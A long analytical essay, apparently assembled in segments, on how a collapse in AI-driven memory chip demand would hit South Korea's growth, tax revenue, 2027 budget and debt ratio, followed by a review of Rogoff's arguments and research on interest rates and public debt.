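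A weaker won would help exporters. If the dollar price of memory fell 30% and each dollar bought 10% more won, Samsung's memory revenue in won would fall 23% instead of 30%. The weaker won would do little to raise chip sales, because customers pay in dollars, but it would make Korean cars and ships more competitive. The won might not fall much against the dollar, though. In a slump scenario from the consultancy Oxford Economics, other rich countries' currencies rise strongly against the dollar because the United States is at the centre of the slump.

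The Bank of Korea could also cut interest rates. Its rate had reached 3% by August, and Lee Hyo-jin reported that the bank raised it to 3.25% in November. That leaves more room for cuts than a year ago. Many Korean borrowers pay variable rates and would feel a cut within months, although its full effect on the economy would take about a year. Inflation could delay the first cut, because the bank expects it to stay above the 2% target and a weaker won would make imported oil and food more expensive. Oxford Economics warns that stubborn inflation could leave central banks with almost no room to help. But a chip slump would itself lower demand and eventually prices, so the bank would be more likely to cut late than to be unable to cut.

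### The official estimates

In August the Bank of Korea considered a case in which AI services take longer to earn money, borrowing becomes more expensive, and large technology companies slow their investment considerably. It estimated that this would lower Korean growth by 0.1 percentage points in 2026 and 0.4 percentage points in 2027, Im and Lee reported.

In a written reply to the lawmaker Ahn Do-geol in October, the bank assumed that chip prices would fall by 10%. It estimated that chip exports would be $50-100 billion lower than forecast, again reducing growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to ifeng's account of a Reuters story. The Chinese reports also put the combined investment of five American technology companies at $80 billion in 2026, evidently a tenth of the right figure. At November's pace, Korea exports about $756 billion of chips a year. A 10% fall would be $76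 billion, near the middle of the bank's range, so the bank has modelled a modest price fall with little loss of volume.

A 10% price fall is small for this industry. The contract price of a standard DRAM chip fell by about two thirds between September 2018 and late 2019, and by about 60% between mid-2022 and September 2023. So the October estimate fits a pause in AI spending better than the crash Rogoff described.

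The November scenario is more severe. The bank combined delays in AI investment, tighter financial conditions and more supply from Chinese makers, and found that memory prices would be 15% lower than in its main forecast in 2027 and 51% lower in 2028. Growth would be 3.4% instead of 4.1% in 2027, and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in 2028. By the end of 2028 the economy would be about 1.5% smaller than in the main forecast. Growth of 3.4% would still be higher than the 2.9% the bank had considered most likely in August.

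The export figures from the same exercise are far more alarming. Hong reports that exports would stay above $1 trillion in 2027 and be around $900 billion in 2028, and that the bank presented this as a sign of resilience. But at November's pace Korea exports about $1.46 trillion of goods a year, so $900 billion would be a fall of 38%. Halving the price of every chip Korea sells would reduce the annual total only to about $1.08 trillion. Either other exports also fall in this scenario, or the bank's main forecast already assumes lower chip prices.

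Real GDP leaves out price changes, so the growth forecast is a fair guide only to jobs and factory output. The export forecast is the better guide for anyone whose income depends on chip profits, including the tax office.

KDI used stronger words than the central bank, writing that growth "could fall sharply" if American companies delayed or cut back data centres or found it harder to borrow. It didn't publish an estimate of the damage from a crash.

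### Three earlier chip downturns

Korea has been through three large chip slumps since 2000. The table gives rounded annual figures from the country's trade and national accounts statistics.

| Downturn | Chip exports | Fall | GDP growth | Exports passed the old peak in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $26 billion to $14 billion | 45% | about 9% to 5% | 2004 |
| 2018-19 | $127 billion to $94 billion | 26% | about 3% to just over 2% | 2021 |
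| 2022-23 | $129 billion to $99 billion | 24% | 2.7% to about 1.5% | 2024 |

GDP grew during each of these slumps. In the last two, growth slowed by about a percentage point, similar to the bank's estimate for 2028. Chips were only part of the cause. The trade war between the United States and China also hurt Korea in 2019, as did high interest rates in 2023. In 2000 the country was still recovering from the Asian financial crisis, so growth would have slowed in 2001 anyway.

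Recovery from each past slump took two to four years and needed a new source of demand. The pandemic increased sales of laptops and servers in 2020 and 2021, and demand from AI ended the slump of 2023. If a cut in AI spending causes the next slump, it is hard to say what new demand would end it.

Korea is much more exposed to a chip slump today than it was in 2023. The electronics industry averaged 7.5% of GDP from 2022 to 2025, according to Lee Do-hoon, and KDI expects it to reach 22-23% in 2026. When chip exports fell by 24% in 2023, Korea lost about $31 billion in exports, or less than 2% of GDP. The same percentage fall from November's level would reduce exports by $181 billion a year, or about 7% of GDP. If the 2023 slump took one percentage point off growth and the industry is now three times as large relative to GDP, a similar slump might take off three percentage points.

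Three points is probably too high, because that estimate attributes the whole slowdown of 2023 to chips. The industry's share of GDP has also tripled mainly because prices rose, while the number of people working in it or building its plants has grown much less. But the central bank's estimate of 0.7 points for 2027 is based on a much gentler price fall than in the last two slumps. If chip prices fell as quickly as they did in 2019, a loss of one to two points of growth in the first full year seems more likely, along with a far larger loss of income.

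### Korea, Taiwan and the United States

In the Oxford Economics scenario, US GDP is 2% below its expected level in 2028 and the euro area's is 1.4% below. Yicai's summary includes no figure for Korea or Taiwan. The Bank of Korea's estimate of 1.5% would put Korea between the United States and Europe, but the two institutions modelled different shocks. Oxford Economics assumed a large fall in American share prices and in investment that is part of US GDP. The fall in share prices matters more in the US because households there own so many shares. The scenario also included wider corporate bond spreads, which raise borrowing costs even for companies that have nothing to do with AI.

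The IMF estimated in January that a correction in AI shares could reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points, according to Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* (2026). This is the same as the Bank of Korea's first two estimates for Korea. The shocks again differ, but Korea would probably lose more than the average country. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published the same month, noted that technology investment was lifting growth more in North America and Asia than elsewhere.

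How much each country has gained from AI may be a better guide to how much it would lose. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the four leading exporters of AI hardware (South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand) beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. Korea grew at an annualized rate of 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%, so it beat its forecast by more than the group's average. If a cut in AI spending reversed these gains, the exporters would lose far more growth than other countries, and Korea would be among the hardest hit. But these figures cover only one quarter, and growth may not fall as fast as it rose.

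Taiwan's factories build to order, so it would probably lose more output than Korea, though Korea would probably lose more income. The United States would suffer from lower share prices and less construction, but it would also pay less for imported chips. Cheaper memory would benefit every country that buys it, which is one reason a slump could hurt Korea's income more than its customers' incomes.

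### Is Korea relatively safe?

Rhee Chang-yong was more hopeful when he was governor of the Bank of Korea, telling the BBC that the AI boom would continue even if there was some bubble. He argued that AI would increase demand for existing types of chips as well as the most advanced ones, because robots and small devices will need them too. Korea would therefore be "in a somewhat safer position" than other countries, according to Bloomingbit's *Bank of Korea Governor Lee Chang-yong* (Lee is another spelling of Rhee). The interview seems to date from late 2025, since he mentioned Korea's new trade agreement with the United States. Memory prices have multiplied since then.

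He has a point about factories, because a plant that makes DRAM for AI servers can also make it for phones, whereas a surplus Nvidia processor can't go into a phone. If hyperscalers bought less, Korean makers could shift production to ordinary memory and keep most of their workers busy. Phone and laptop makers, who have been paying very high prices, would welcome the extra supply.

But other buyers wouldn't pay what hyperscalers pay now. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a 10% change in price changes purchases by about 2%. Halving the price would then raise sales volume by about 15%, but revenue would still fall by 43%. The prices of ordinary chips and AI memory would fall together, so selling both diversifies Korea's customers much more than its income.

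The last slump doesn't support him either. Korea already depended on smartphones as well as servers by 2023, according to the Asia Business Daily, yet its chip exports fell by 24% that year.

Robots and smart devices could eventually need a great deal of memory, but that demand would have to arrive within a year or two to protect Korea in 2027 or 2028. Chinese makers would also compete for the orders, since they are best at making ordinary memory. Rhee himself sounded more worried in September 2026, when he warned about Chinese chip makers, though he still said the boom could remain a major blessing for Korea if it lasted another 5 to 10 years, according to Lee Yeon-woo.

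## What would a downturn do to Korea's public finances?

If chip profits collapsed in January 2027, the Korean government would still collect a lot of corporate tax that March, because companies pay much of their tax months after they earn the profit. The budget would be hit hardest in 2028, when the government plans to spend 9% more than it proposed for 2027.

### How chip profits reach the treasury

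Korean companies pay corporate tax mainly in August, when they pay in advance on the first half of the year, and the following March, when they pay the rest. Asia Economy (2026) expected the chip boom to start raising tax revenue with the August 2026 payments. Companies can pay part of the August bill in September. Corporate tax revenue that month was 36.2 trillion won, 187.6% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's tax revenue surges 91.6 pct in September* (2026).

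A chip maker that earns 40 trillion won every six months and pays a quarter of it in tax owes 10 trillion each March and August. If its profit fell to 10 trillion won every six months from January 2027, it would still pay 10 trillion that March, for the second half of 2026, and then 2.5 trillion in August. Its payments would fall from 20 trillion won in 2026 to 12.5 trillion in 2027 and 5 trillion in 2028, so compared with 2026, the treasury would lose twice as much in the second year of the slump as in the first.

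Income tax on bonuses is also delayed, because the big bonuses reward the previous year's profits. But the government receives tax on share trading within about a month. Sellers of KOSPI shares pay 0.2% of the sale price, and most of this tax is legally a special tax for rural development. They owe it even on a loss, so a crash with heavy trading can bring in as much as a rally, but the revenue disappears when people stop trading.

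### The 2026 windfall

Korea collected 385.0 trillion won in national taxes from January to September 2026, 95.4 trillion more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026). Corporate tax accounted for 51.9 trillion of the increase, income tax for 15.7 trillion and the two taxes on share trading for 17.8 trillion.

The share trading windfall has already faded. Through September, those two taxes raised an average of 2 trillion won more per month than a year earlier. In October they raised only 0.3 trillion won more, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits* (2026).

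The original 2026 budget was based on 390 trillion won of tax revenue. Kwon Koo-sung (2026) reported in *반도체 호황에 9월까지 국세 95조 더 걷혀…법인세·증권거래세 큰 폭 증가* that receipts to September were about 80% of the government's revised estimate, which implies 475-480 trillion won for the year. That is roughly 85-90 trillion won more than budgeted, a windfall from an unusual boom that may not recur.

The government spent about 25 trillion won of it on a supplementary budget in the spring to soften the economic effects of the Middle East crisis. The finance minister told parliament that tax revenue could fund that budget without new bonds, according to Bloomberg's *S.Korea Sees Strong Tax Revenue, Eyes Extra Budget Without Bonds* (2026). Much of the rest has reduced the deficit. Korea usually judges its budget by the managed balance, which leaves out the social security funds because their surpluses are meant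 for future pensions. The managed deficit was 32.0 trillion won through September, 70.5 trillion smaller than a year earlier.

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix pay a large part of the corporate tax. In May, Lim Jae-gyun of KB Securities, quoted in the Financial News, estimated that in 2027 Samsung would pay 74.9 trillion won on an operating profit of 300 trillion, and SK hynix 49.9 trillion on 200 trillion. Together that is 21% of the national tax revenue in the 2027 budget. Profits have since exceeded those assumptions. If chip companies earn nearly 700 trillion won in 2026, as the Bank of Korea's governor expects, their tax at the same rate would be about 175 trillion won, or 30% of that revenue.

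In the earlier example, halving the price of memory cut SK hynix's operating profit by 63%. A fall of that size at both companies would cost the treasury between 80 and 110 trillion won a year in corporate tax alone. The Bank of Korea's November scenario puts 2028 memory prices 51% below its main forecast, so the example isn't outlandish.

### The 2027 budget

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, the legal deadline. It allows 825 trillion won of spending (about $621 billion), 13.3% more than the original 2026 budget, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026). Lawmakers cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposal and added 10.3 trillion, according to Oh Jung-eun's *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living* (2026), an article on the government's website.

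The government's budget proposal assumed 584.4 trillion won of tax revenue, about 50% more than in the original 2026 budget (the Financial News' *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year*, 2026). Even so, the enacted budget has a managed deficit of 7.8 trillion won, and government debt will pass 1,500 trillion won for the first time, according to Kwon's *나랏빚 1500조 시대… "향후 세수 감소 땐 지출 감당 안 돼* (2026).

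The government's forecast for 2027 tax revenue rose very quickly from the original 412 trillion won. In July the budget minister, Park Hong-keun, said revenue would exceed 500 trillion, according to the Financial News' *Park Hong-keun* (2026), and seven weeks later the forecast in the budget proposal was 584.4 trillion. If revenue were only 412 trillion and the government spent the full enacted budget, the deficit would be about 180 trillion won, or close to 6% of GDP.

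Part of the money goes into a new Future Response Fund, which some English reports call the Future Fund. It receives tax revenue above a ten-year trend, plus savings from a change in school funding. The government proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won. It planned to spend 45.4 trillion in 2027 on young people, new industries, the regions and education, use 12.5 trillion to reduce bond sales, and keep 104.4 trillion in reserve. Vice finance minister Jo Yong-beom compared the fund to a "dam", because money in the ordinary budget must be spent within the year (the Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth*, 2026).

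The main opposition party wanted to repay debt instead. The compromise lets the government adjust the fund's spending by only 20% without asking parliament, down from 30%, and gives it a legal basis for using surplus money to redeem bonds (The Korea Times, 2026, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*). Parliament also reduced bond sales further, for a total cut of 17.5 trillion won, which left the debt ratio at 48.0% (Kim Hyun-gu, 2026, *국채 발행 17.5조 줄인다지만…세수 호황에도 늘어나는 나랏빚*).

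Under the original proposal, the government would have sold 100.1 trillion won of bonds to cover its ordinary budget in the same year as it put 104.4 trillion won in reserve (Lee Kang, 2026, *지출 93조·기금 104조 다 늘렸다…확장재정 이자만 35조 '눈덩이'*). The debt ratio counts the bonds but not the reserve, so it makes Korea's finances look worse than they are. Using the whole reserve to reduce debt would have lowered the proposed ratio from 48.3% to about 45%. The reserve would help in a crash only if the government still had it by then, and it would last about a year if lost tax revenue came to 80-110 trillion won a year.

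A proposed change to school funding could make a crash harder on the central government. Since 1972 a fixed share of most national taxes, now 20.79%, has gone to local education offices. If revenue from those taxes falls by 100 trillion won, grants to schools fall by almost 21 trillion, so schools bear about a fifth of the loss. The government wants to base the grant on economic growth and the number of school-age children instead, and to top it up if it would otherwise fall. This would save the central government money in a boom, 32 trillion won in 2027, but in a slump the government would have to bear the schools' share of the loss as well as its own.

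### The plan to 2030

The Ministry of Planning and Budget presented its 2026–2030 fiscal plan with the budget proposal in September. The figures below, in trillions of won, come from the Financial News' reports and, for interest and debt, from NewsTomato's *2030년 나랏빚 이자만 53조…적자성 채무도 1300조 돌파* (2026).

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 727.9 | 820.9 | 894.6 | 957.4 | 1,005.2 |
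| Interest on government debt | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| Debt that taxpayers must repay | 1,025.2 | 1,117.1 | 1,192.4 | 1,245.8 | about 1,312 |

The last row leaves out debt matched by assets such as foreign currency or housing loans. With that debt included, total debt would rise under the plan from 1,412 trillion won in 2026 to 1,734 trillion in 2030, or 49.0% of GDP, according to the Financial News' *Fiscal spending to top 1,000 trillion won by 2030* (2026).

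The five annual budgets in the table add up to about 4,406 trillion won, so 4,400 trillion is the better figure for the plan itself. The same report says President Lee's government will spend at least 4,500 trillion won over its five-year term, and other articles have repeated that figure. Supplementary budgets could make up some of the difference.

Critics have also attacked the plan's assumption that tax revenue will grow by an average of 13.4% a year. About three quarters of the increase comes in 2027. Growth of 13.4% a year would take revenue from 390 trillion won in the original 2026 budget to about 645 trillion in 2030. The plan expects 584.4 trillion in 2027, so revenue needs to grow by only about 3.4% a year after that. The plan therefore needs tax revenue to stay at its new level, or other taxes to replace any tax revenue lost from the chip industry, but it doesn't need chip profits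 to keep soaring. Korea Pro warned that the windfall may disappear from 2029.

Spending grows by about 7% a year over the same three years, roughly twice as fast as tax revenue. The managed deficit, which shrinks from 107 trillion won in 2026 to 3 trillion in the 2027 proposal, therefore returns to 100 trillion by 2030 even without a crash. Lee Hee-kyung (2026) notes in *'관리재정수지' 적자 줄었지만… 2028년부터 다시 악화* that the deficit starts to widen again in 2028.

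### Why a boom flatters the debt ratio

Debt of 1,734 trillion won at 49% of GDP implies a GDP of about 3,539 trillion won in 2030.

| 2030 | GDP (trillion won) | Debt (trillion won) | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government plan | 3,539 | 1,734 | 49% |
| GDP 10% lower | 3,185 | 1,734 | 54% |
| GDP 10% lower, 150 trillion of extra borrowing | 3,185 | 1,884 | 59% |

In the second row, the government hasn't borrowed a single won more than it planned, yet its debt ratio is five points higher.

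A 10% GDP shortfall isn't directly comparable with the Bank of Korea's estimate that three simultaneous shocks would lower output by about 1.5%, because the debt ratio uses GDP at current prices and the bank's estimate removes price changes. If chip sales are worth a quarter of GDP, as in the earlier example, a 40% fall in chip prices takes 10% off GDP at current prices even with every factory running. Prices could recover by 2030, since past slumps lasted two to four years, and the plan may already assume some decline. On the other hand, if memory prices halve, two years of lost corporate tax would exceed the 150 trillion won of extra borrowing.

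In 2026 the same effect worked in Korea's favour. The proposed budget raised debt by 106 trillion won in 2027, but the debt-to-GDP ratio fell from 51.6% in the original 2026 budget to 48.3%. If GDP in 2027 were only 4% higher than the original 2026 budget implied, the same debt would be about 53% of GDP. Unexpected GDP growth, much of it due to memory chip prices, therefore lowered the ratio by about five percentage points.

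In April, the Financial News' *National Debt Ratio Surging...Could Reach 60% of GDP by 2030* (2026) described Korea's debt as getting out of hand. Under the September plan, the government would still borrow more every year, but debt would be 49% of GDP in 2030. Higher tax revenue explains some of the improvement and higher GDP explains much of the rest, and both depend on chip prices.

The headline ratio also leaves out some obligations. Kim Beom-ju of the news agency Newspim reported in November that state-guaranteed debt and the debts of public institutions are growing quickly while the ratio falls. The state has to pay on a guarantee only if the borrower defaults, which is more likely in a slump.

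### The shortfalls of 2023 and 2024

Korea's last chip slump caused two large tax revenue shortfalls. The table compares tax revenue with the original budget for each year, in trillions of won.

| Year | Original budget | Collected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400.5 | 344.1 | −56.4 (−14%) |
| 2024 | 367.3 | 336.5 | −30.8 (−8%) |
| 2025 | 382.4 | 373.9 | −8.5 (−2%) |
| 2026 | 390.2 | 475-480 (estimate) | about +85 to +90 (+22-23%) |

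The shortfalls followed a boom in tax revenue, which was 48 trillion won higher in January to October 2022 than a year before. Even then, Kwon Hae-young wrote in *Ministry of Economy and Finance, 'October National Tax Revenue Status'* that revenue would probably fall considerably in 2023 because company profits were weakening. The finance ministry had the same warning signs and still overestimated revenue by 56 trillion won.

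Revenue fell again in 2024, even though chip exports had started to recover, because companies were paying tax on their poor 2023 profits. Samsung's parent company made an operating loss in 2023 and paid no corporate tax in March 2024. By September 2024, national tax revenue was 11.3 trillion won below the already weak level a year earlier, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Economy and Finance, September National Tax Revenue Status*.

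Along with chips, a housing slump contributed by reducing tax revenue from property sales. But Samsung and SK hynix were a much smaller part of the tax base then. An error of 14% in 2027 would mean a shortfall of 82 trillion won.

Forecasting has not obviously improved either. From 2011 to 2020 the average error was 4.8%, according to Asia Economy's *Announcement of 2025 National Tax Revenue Re-estimate* (2025). The ministry came close in 2025, collecting 1.8 trillion won more than its supplementary budget assumed (the Financial News' *National Tax Revenue Rose by 1.8 Trillion Won Last Year*, 2026). It then underestimated 2026 revenue by more than a fifth, apparently because it did not foresee how high chip profits would be.

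### The cost of ageing

About a fifth of Koreans are 65 or older, and the national statistics office expects the share to reach 40% by 2050. Because pensions and other benefits are set by law, spending on them rises as more people qualify, regardless of chip prices. The government expects this mandatory spending to grow by 8.5% a year through 2030, reaching as much as 53.5% of the budget, or nearly 540 trillion won.

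At that rate, mandatory spending would rise by almost 120 trillion won between 2027 and 2030. The plan forecasts that total government revenue, including pension contributions, will rise by only about 104 trillion won. Even if that forecast proves right, benefits and other legal obligations would use up all the growth in revenue after 2027, and the government would have to borrow or cut elsewhere to pay for anything new.

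Another reason, besides ageing, is that the government has widened benefits such as the allowance for children up to 12 and payments to young people and rural residents. The Financial News stresses how difficult it is to withdraw them. Rogoff warned in Seoul against permanent commitments of this kind. Lee Young-sook of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs told the newspaper that income gaps and the need for long-term care will grow even faster as more people pass 75.

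Korea does save some money because it has fewer children. The new formula for school grants takes this into account. Such a reform is probably easier to pass in a boom, when the government can promise that no school will lose money.

Without further reforms, ageing will affect the public finances far more than one chip slump would. In September 2025, before the boom had lifted the forecasts, the finance ministry projected that debt would reach about 156% of GDP by 2065 if policy stayed the same. In the example above, a crash adds ten percentage points to the ratio.

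### The government's defence

The government tells its critics that the debt ratio will stay below 50%, which it considers safe, according to Edaily's *2030년 나라살림 1000조 시대 열린다* (2026) and Jeong. It also argues that spending on industry, infrastructure and young people will speed up economic growth, which will pay for later budgets. Park Hong-keun says the government will achieve "two goals at once", growth and sounder public finances.

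In July, Park called the extra revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity but said the government must not spend it carelessly all at once. The Financial News reported that he divided the government's term into two phases, with rapid spending growth in 2026 and 2027 and slower growth from 2028. Planned spending growth falls from 12.8% in 2027 to 9% in 2028, 7% in 2029 and 5% in 2030. But the 2028 increase is still more than twice the 4% annual GDP growth projected in the plan after 2027. If a crash comes in 2027, parliament will be debating that increase just as corporate tax revenue collapses.

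The promise to keep debt below 50% of GDP leaves little room for error. With debt of 1,734 trillion won, the ratio would pass 50% if GDP in 2030 were 2% lower than planned. If chip sales are a quarter of GDP, an 8% fall in chip prices would be enough. Although nothing special happens at 50% and most rich countries owe much more, a government that justifies its spending by staying below 50% would find it hard to explain why 54% is also safe.

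Whether the investment pays for itself depends on what the money buys. If the government borrows 100 won at 3.5%, it pays 3.5 won a year in interest. National taxes are about 19% of GDP in the 2027 budget, so annual GDP has to be about 19 won higher, permanently, for the extra taxes to cover the interest. Counting local taxes and pension contributions makes the required increase somewhat smaller. A power line that lets a finished chip plant open could easily add that much to GDP, but a hotel subsidy in a shrinking town, which the new fund also offers, probably couldn't.

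Only part of the budget is investment in this sense. The proposal had 21.3 trillion won for three large projects, including new chip production bases, and 62.8 trillion for other industries, energy and small companies, together about a tenth of all spending. It had 117.1 trillion for the regions, vulnerable households and wider welfare. President Lee presented the budget to parliament on 2 November as "growth for all", according to Ji Da-gyum (2026), in *Record 2027 budget aims at 'growth for all'*, but most of the 117.1 trillion won't raise growth enough to pay for itself. There are still good reasons to spend on poor households during a boom that has mostly enriched two companies.

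The government wants to raise potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain without overheating, to 3% a year. The Bank of Korea estimates an average of 2.4% for 2026-28, which would be the first increase since the 2000s, and attributes it to the surge in chip exports, according to The Investor. Closing the 0.6-point gap would make GDP about 6% larger after ten years, and at today's tax rates the treasury would collect roughly 35 trillion won more a year, in 2027 money. That is less than half of what the treasury could lose in one year if memory prices halved.

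The investment also depends partly on the same industry. If demand for AI chips holds up, the new chip production bases will raise growth and tax revenue will probably meet the forecasts. If demand collapses, the bases will be partly empty and tax revenue will fall, so the government won't get the promised growth when it needs it to pay its debts. Investing in other industries is a better hedge, provided they have customers other than the hyperscalers.

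## Does research on public debt support Rogoff's advice?

The 2027 budget leaves Korea's public debt at 48% of GDP, well under half the American figure. Even if a crash added ten percentage points, Korea would still owe less relative to its economy than most rich countries. So it isn't obvious why the country should turn down useful spending to keep its debt low. Rogoff's answer draws on research about interest rates and financial crises that economists have disputed for more than a decade. In one of those disputes, his critics found an embarrassing mistake he had made.

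### Why money was cheap after 2008

The Harvard economist Alvin Hansen introduced the term secular stagnation in the late 1930s ("secular" here means lasting for generations). He thought the American population was growing too slowly to keep companies investing. A young, growing population needs houses, which take a lot of capital to build, while old people mostly need services, which take much less capital.

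Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013. In his version, people want to save more than companies want to invest. Interest rates fall to balance saving and investment, but central banks can't push them far below zero, so demand stays too weak to employ everyone. Governments can help by borrowing the surplus savings and spending them, year after year. According to Rogoff, Summers and a co-author estimated in 2019 that global real interest rates would have been about three percentage points lower still without the deficits and old-age programmes that governments had added since the early 1970s.

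In a debt supercycle, as Rogoff described it in 2015, rising property and share prices give people more collateral, so they borrow more and push prices up further. When prices fall, the process runs in reverse. Households and companies spend years paying off debt instead of buying things, damaged banks lend less, and regulators steer savings towards government bonds. Interest rates stay low until borrowers have paid down their debts, which can take a decade but not a century. In *Debt Supercycle vs. Secular Stagnation*, Alfaro (2024) compared this with the Great Depression, which Hansen blamed on a lasting lack of investment and Ben Bernanke later explained as a long but temporary financial crisis.

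According to *Note to Self*, a commentary from the Washington research group Equitable Growth, a debt crisis requires write-offs and new capital for banks, while secular stagnation requires the government to take over part of the country's investment permanently.

Rogoff's best evidence is the speed of the fall in rates. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds dropped by almost 3.5 percentage points between June 2007 and November 2012, which is too fast for population ageing to explain. Yields have since risen a long way, and Rogoff says he was right in an August interview, the Hoover Institution's *Real Interest Rates And Fiscal Prudence* (2026).

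Rogoff was right that rates would rise, but they could have risen for reasons Summers would accept. If the problem was too little demand, enormous government deficits and a trillion dollars a year of AI investment would fix it. Not every central bank has revised its view, either. Angeloni (2026), in *Three Lessons from Jackson Hole for Governments and Central Banks*, notes that the European Central Bank recently reaffirmed its estimate that the euro area's natural interest rate, the one that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, is zero after inflation. Angeloni expects such estimates to rise.

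If AI investment collapsed, Summers would expect interest rates to fall because demand had weakened. Rogoff also says rates fall after financial crises. A government that lenders still trusted could therefore probably borrow cheaply in the slump, which should reassure Korea a little.

### The debt equation

The debt ratio changes from one year to the next like this:

change in debt ratio = (*r* − *g*) × debt ratio − primary balance

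Here *r* is the average interest rate the government pays on its debt and *g* is the growth rate of GDP. Both must include inflation, or both must leave it out. The primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a percentage of GDP. (The exact formula divides the first term by 1 + *g*, which makes little difference when growth is slow.)

Korea's own plan for 2030 has debt at roughly 49% of GDP, an interest rate of roughly 3% and GDP growth of roughly 4%. If those figures held, interest would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the debt ratio and growth would take off about 2, so the government could run a primary deficit of about 0.5% of GDP every year without the ratio rising.

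Rogoff argued in Seoul that AI won't rescue heavily indebted governments, because faster productivity growth also raises real interest rates. If the real interest rate and the growth rate both rise by one point, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the path of the debt ratio. This holds at any level of debt, so it applies to Korea as well as the United States.

Jeong reported a slightly different version of the argument, in which interest costs rise by as much as tax revenue. This version is less sound. If taxes take 30% of GDP, an extra point of growth raises revenue by 0.3% of GDP in the first year, 0.6% in the second and so on. An extra point of interest on debt of 126.8% of GDP, the American ratio, costs about 1.3% of GDP a year once the government has refinanced all its bonds. The additional revenue would overtake that cost in the fifth year if the government didn't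 let spending grow with the economy. Most governments do let it grow, partly because public employees such as nurses and teachers expect their pay to keep up with other workers' pay.

### Would interest rates rise as much as growth?

In the standard textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus σ times the growth rate of their consumption. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. The more strongly people prefer a steady standard of living, the higher σ is. An extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by one point if σ is 1 and by two points if σ is 2. Published estimates of σ fall both above and below 1.

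The table starts with interest and growth both at 4% and a primary balance of zero, which would keep debt ratios constant. AI then raises growth to 5% for ten years.

| Increase in interest rate | Debt ratio after ten years, starting at 49% | Starting at 126.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 115.2% |
| 0.5 points | 46.7% | 120.9% |
| 1 point | 49.0% | 126.8% |
| 2 points | 53.9% | 139.4% |

Even in the best case, a decade of faster growth lowers the U.S. debt ratio by less than 12 percentage points. Rogoff's conclusion about the United States therefore holds up fairly well even if interest rates rise less than he expects.

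Interest rates would probably rise by less than growth if the gains went mainly to rich people, who save much of any extra income, or if workers saved more because they feared AI. Rates could rise by more than growth if companies borrowed heavily to build data centres long before the productivity gains arrived. A government in debt would fare worst if the building boom pushed up interest rates and the productivity gains never came.

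In that case, one extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost 1.27% of GDP a year at the American debt ratio and 0.49% at Korea's. The US government owes more than $40 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn, so it would pay over $400 billion more a year. Korea would pay about 17 trillion won more a year on its planned 2030 debt. That is only about a fifth of the corporate tax Korea could lose in a year if memory prices halved, so Rogoff's warning about interest rates matters much less to Korea than his warning about boom revenue.

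### Seven centuries of interest rates

In *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022) assembled interest rates on long-term government debt since the 14th century and subtracted estimates of expected inflation to get real rates. The data cover Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. Real rates fell by an average of about 1.7 percentage points per century. When a shock pushed rates away from this trend, half the gap usually closed within one to three years.

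A trend that gentle accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of the fall between 2007 and 2012. On this evidence, rates after the financial crisis were far below the trend, and a finance minister should have expected them to rise back toward it. But the trend still slopes down, so the study doesn't predict a return to the very high real rates of the 1980s.

The decade after the crisis does not fit these findings well. With a half-life of two years, a gap of three points should shrink to 1.5 points after two years and 0.75 after four. But real Treasury yields averaged about zero from 2012 to 2021. Perhaps the euro crisis and then the pandemic kept pushing yields down. Or perhaps rates now take longer to recover, since the estimated half-lives lengthened after 1914. NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective* also finds no downward trend in data for the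 last 150 years.

Another result casts doubt on what Rogoff said in Seoul. In a paper whose final version appeared in the American Economic Review in 2024, Rogoff and colleagues found that for most of history real interest rates moved in the opposite direction to both output growth and population growth. This is a problem for Summers's argument, which depends on slow growth and ageing producing low rates, but it is equally a problem for the claim that AI-driven growth will produce high ones. In his 2024 conference paper, Rogoff admits that the link between growth and interest rates is weak in long-run data, but relies on the fact that almost any economic model contains it.

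Medieval growth may be a poor guide to AI because output in 1400 depended on plague and harvests, and few lenders expected a technological boom. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish studied how transformative AI would affect real interest rates and found that rates and growth have tended to move together across countries in recent decades. It seems reasonable to expect AI-driven growth to push rates up, but nobody has shown that rates would rise one for one with growth.

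### Do countries with low debt cope better?

Rogoff told his audience that studies support his advice, but he didn't name them. Research by Christina and David Romer, two economists at Berkeley, fits the description. Their 2019 paper, *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, covered 30 OECD countries, including Korea, from 1980 to 2017. They read the OECD's half-yearly reports on each country and graded its banking troubles from 0 to 15, with 7 as the start of a serious crisis. They then followed GDP for five years and checked whether it varied with the government's debt before the trouble began.

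When debt had been about 25% of GDP, output typically fell by less than 1% after a crisis, compared with about 7% when debt had been about 95%. The likely reason is that governments with low debt loosened their budgets by 2-3% of GDP, while those with high debt tightened theirs by more than 3% during the slump.

The Romers assume that the effect rises linearly with debt, so their figures give a rough idea of Korea's potential loss. Each ten points on the debt ratio deepens the fall in output by about 0.9% of GDP, so Korea would lose about 3% of GDP with debt at 49% and about 4% with debt at 59%. The extra ten points are worth avoiding, but Korea would suffer most of the loss without them.

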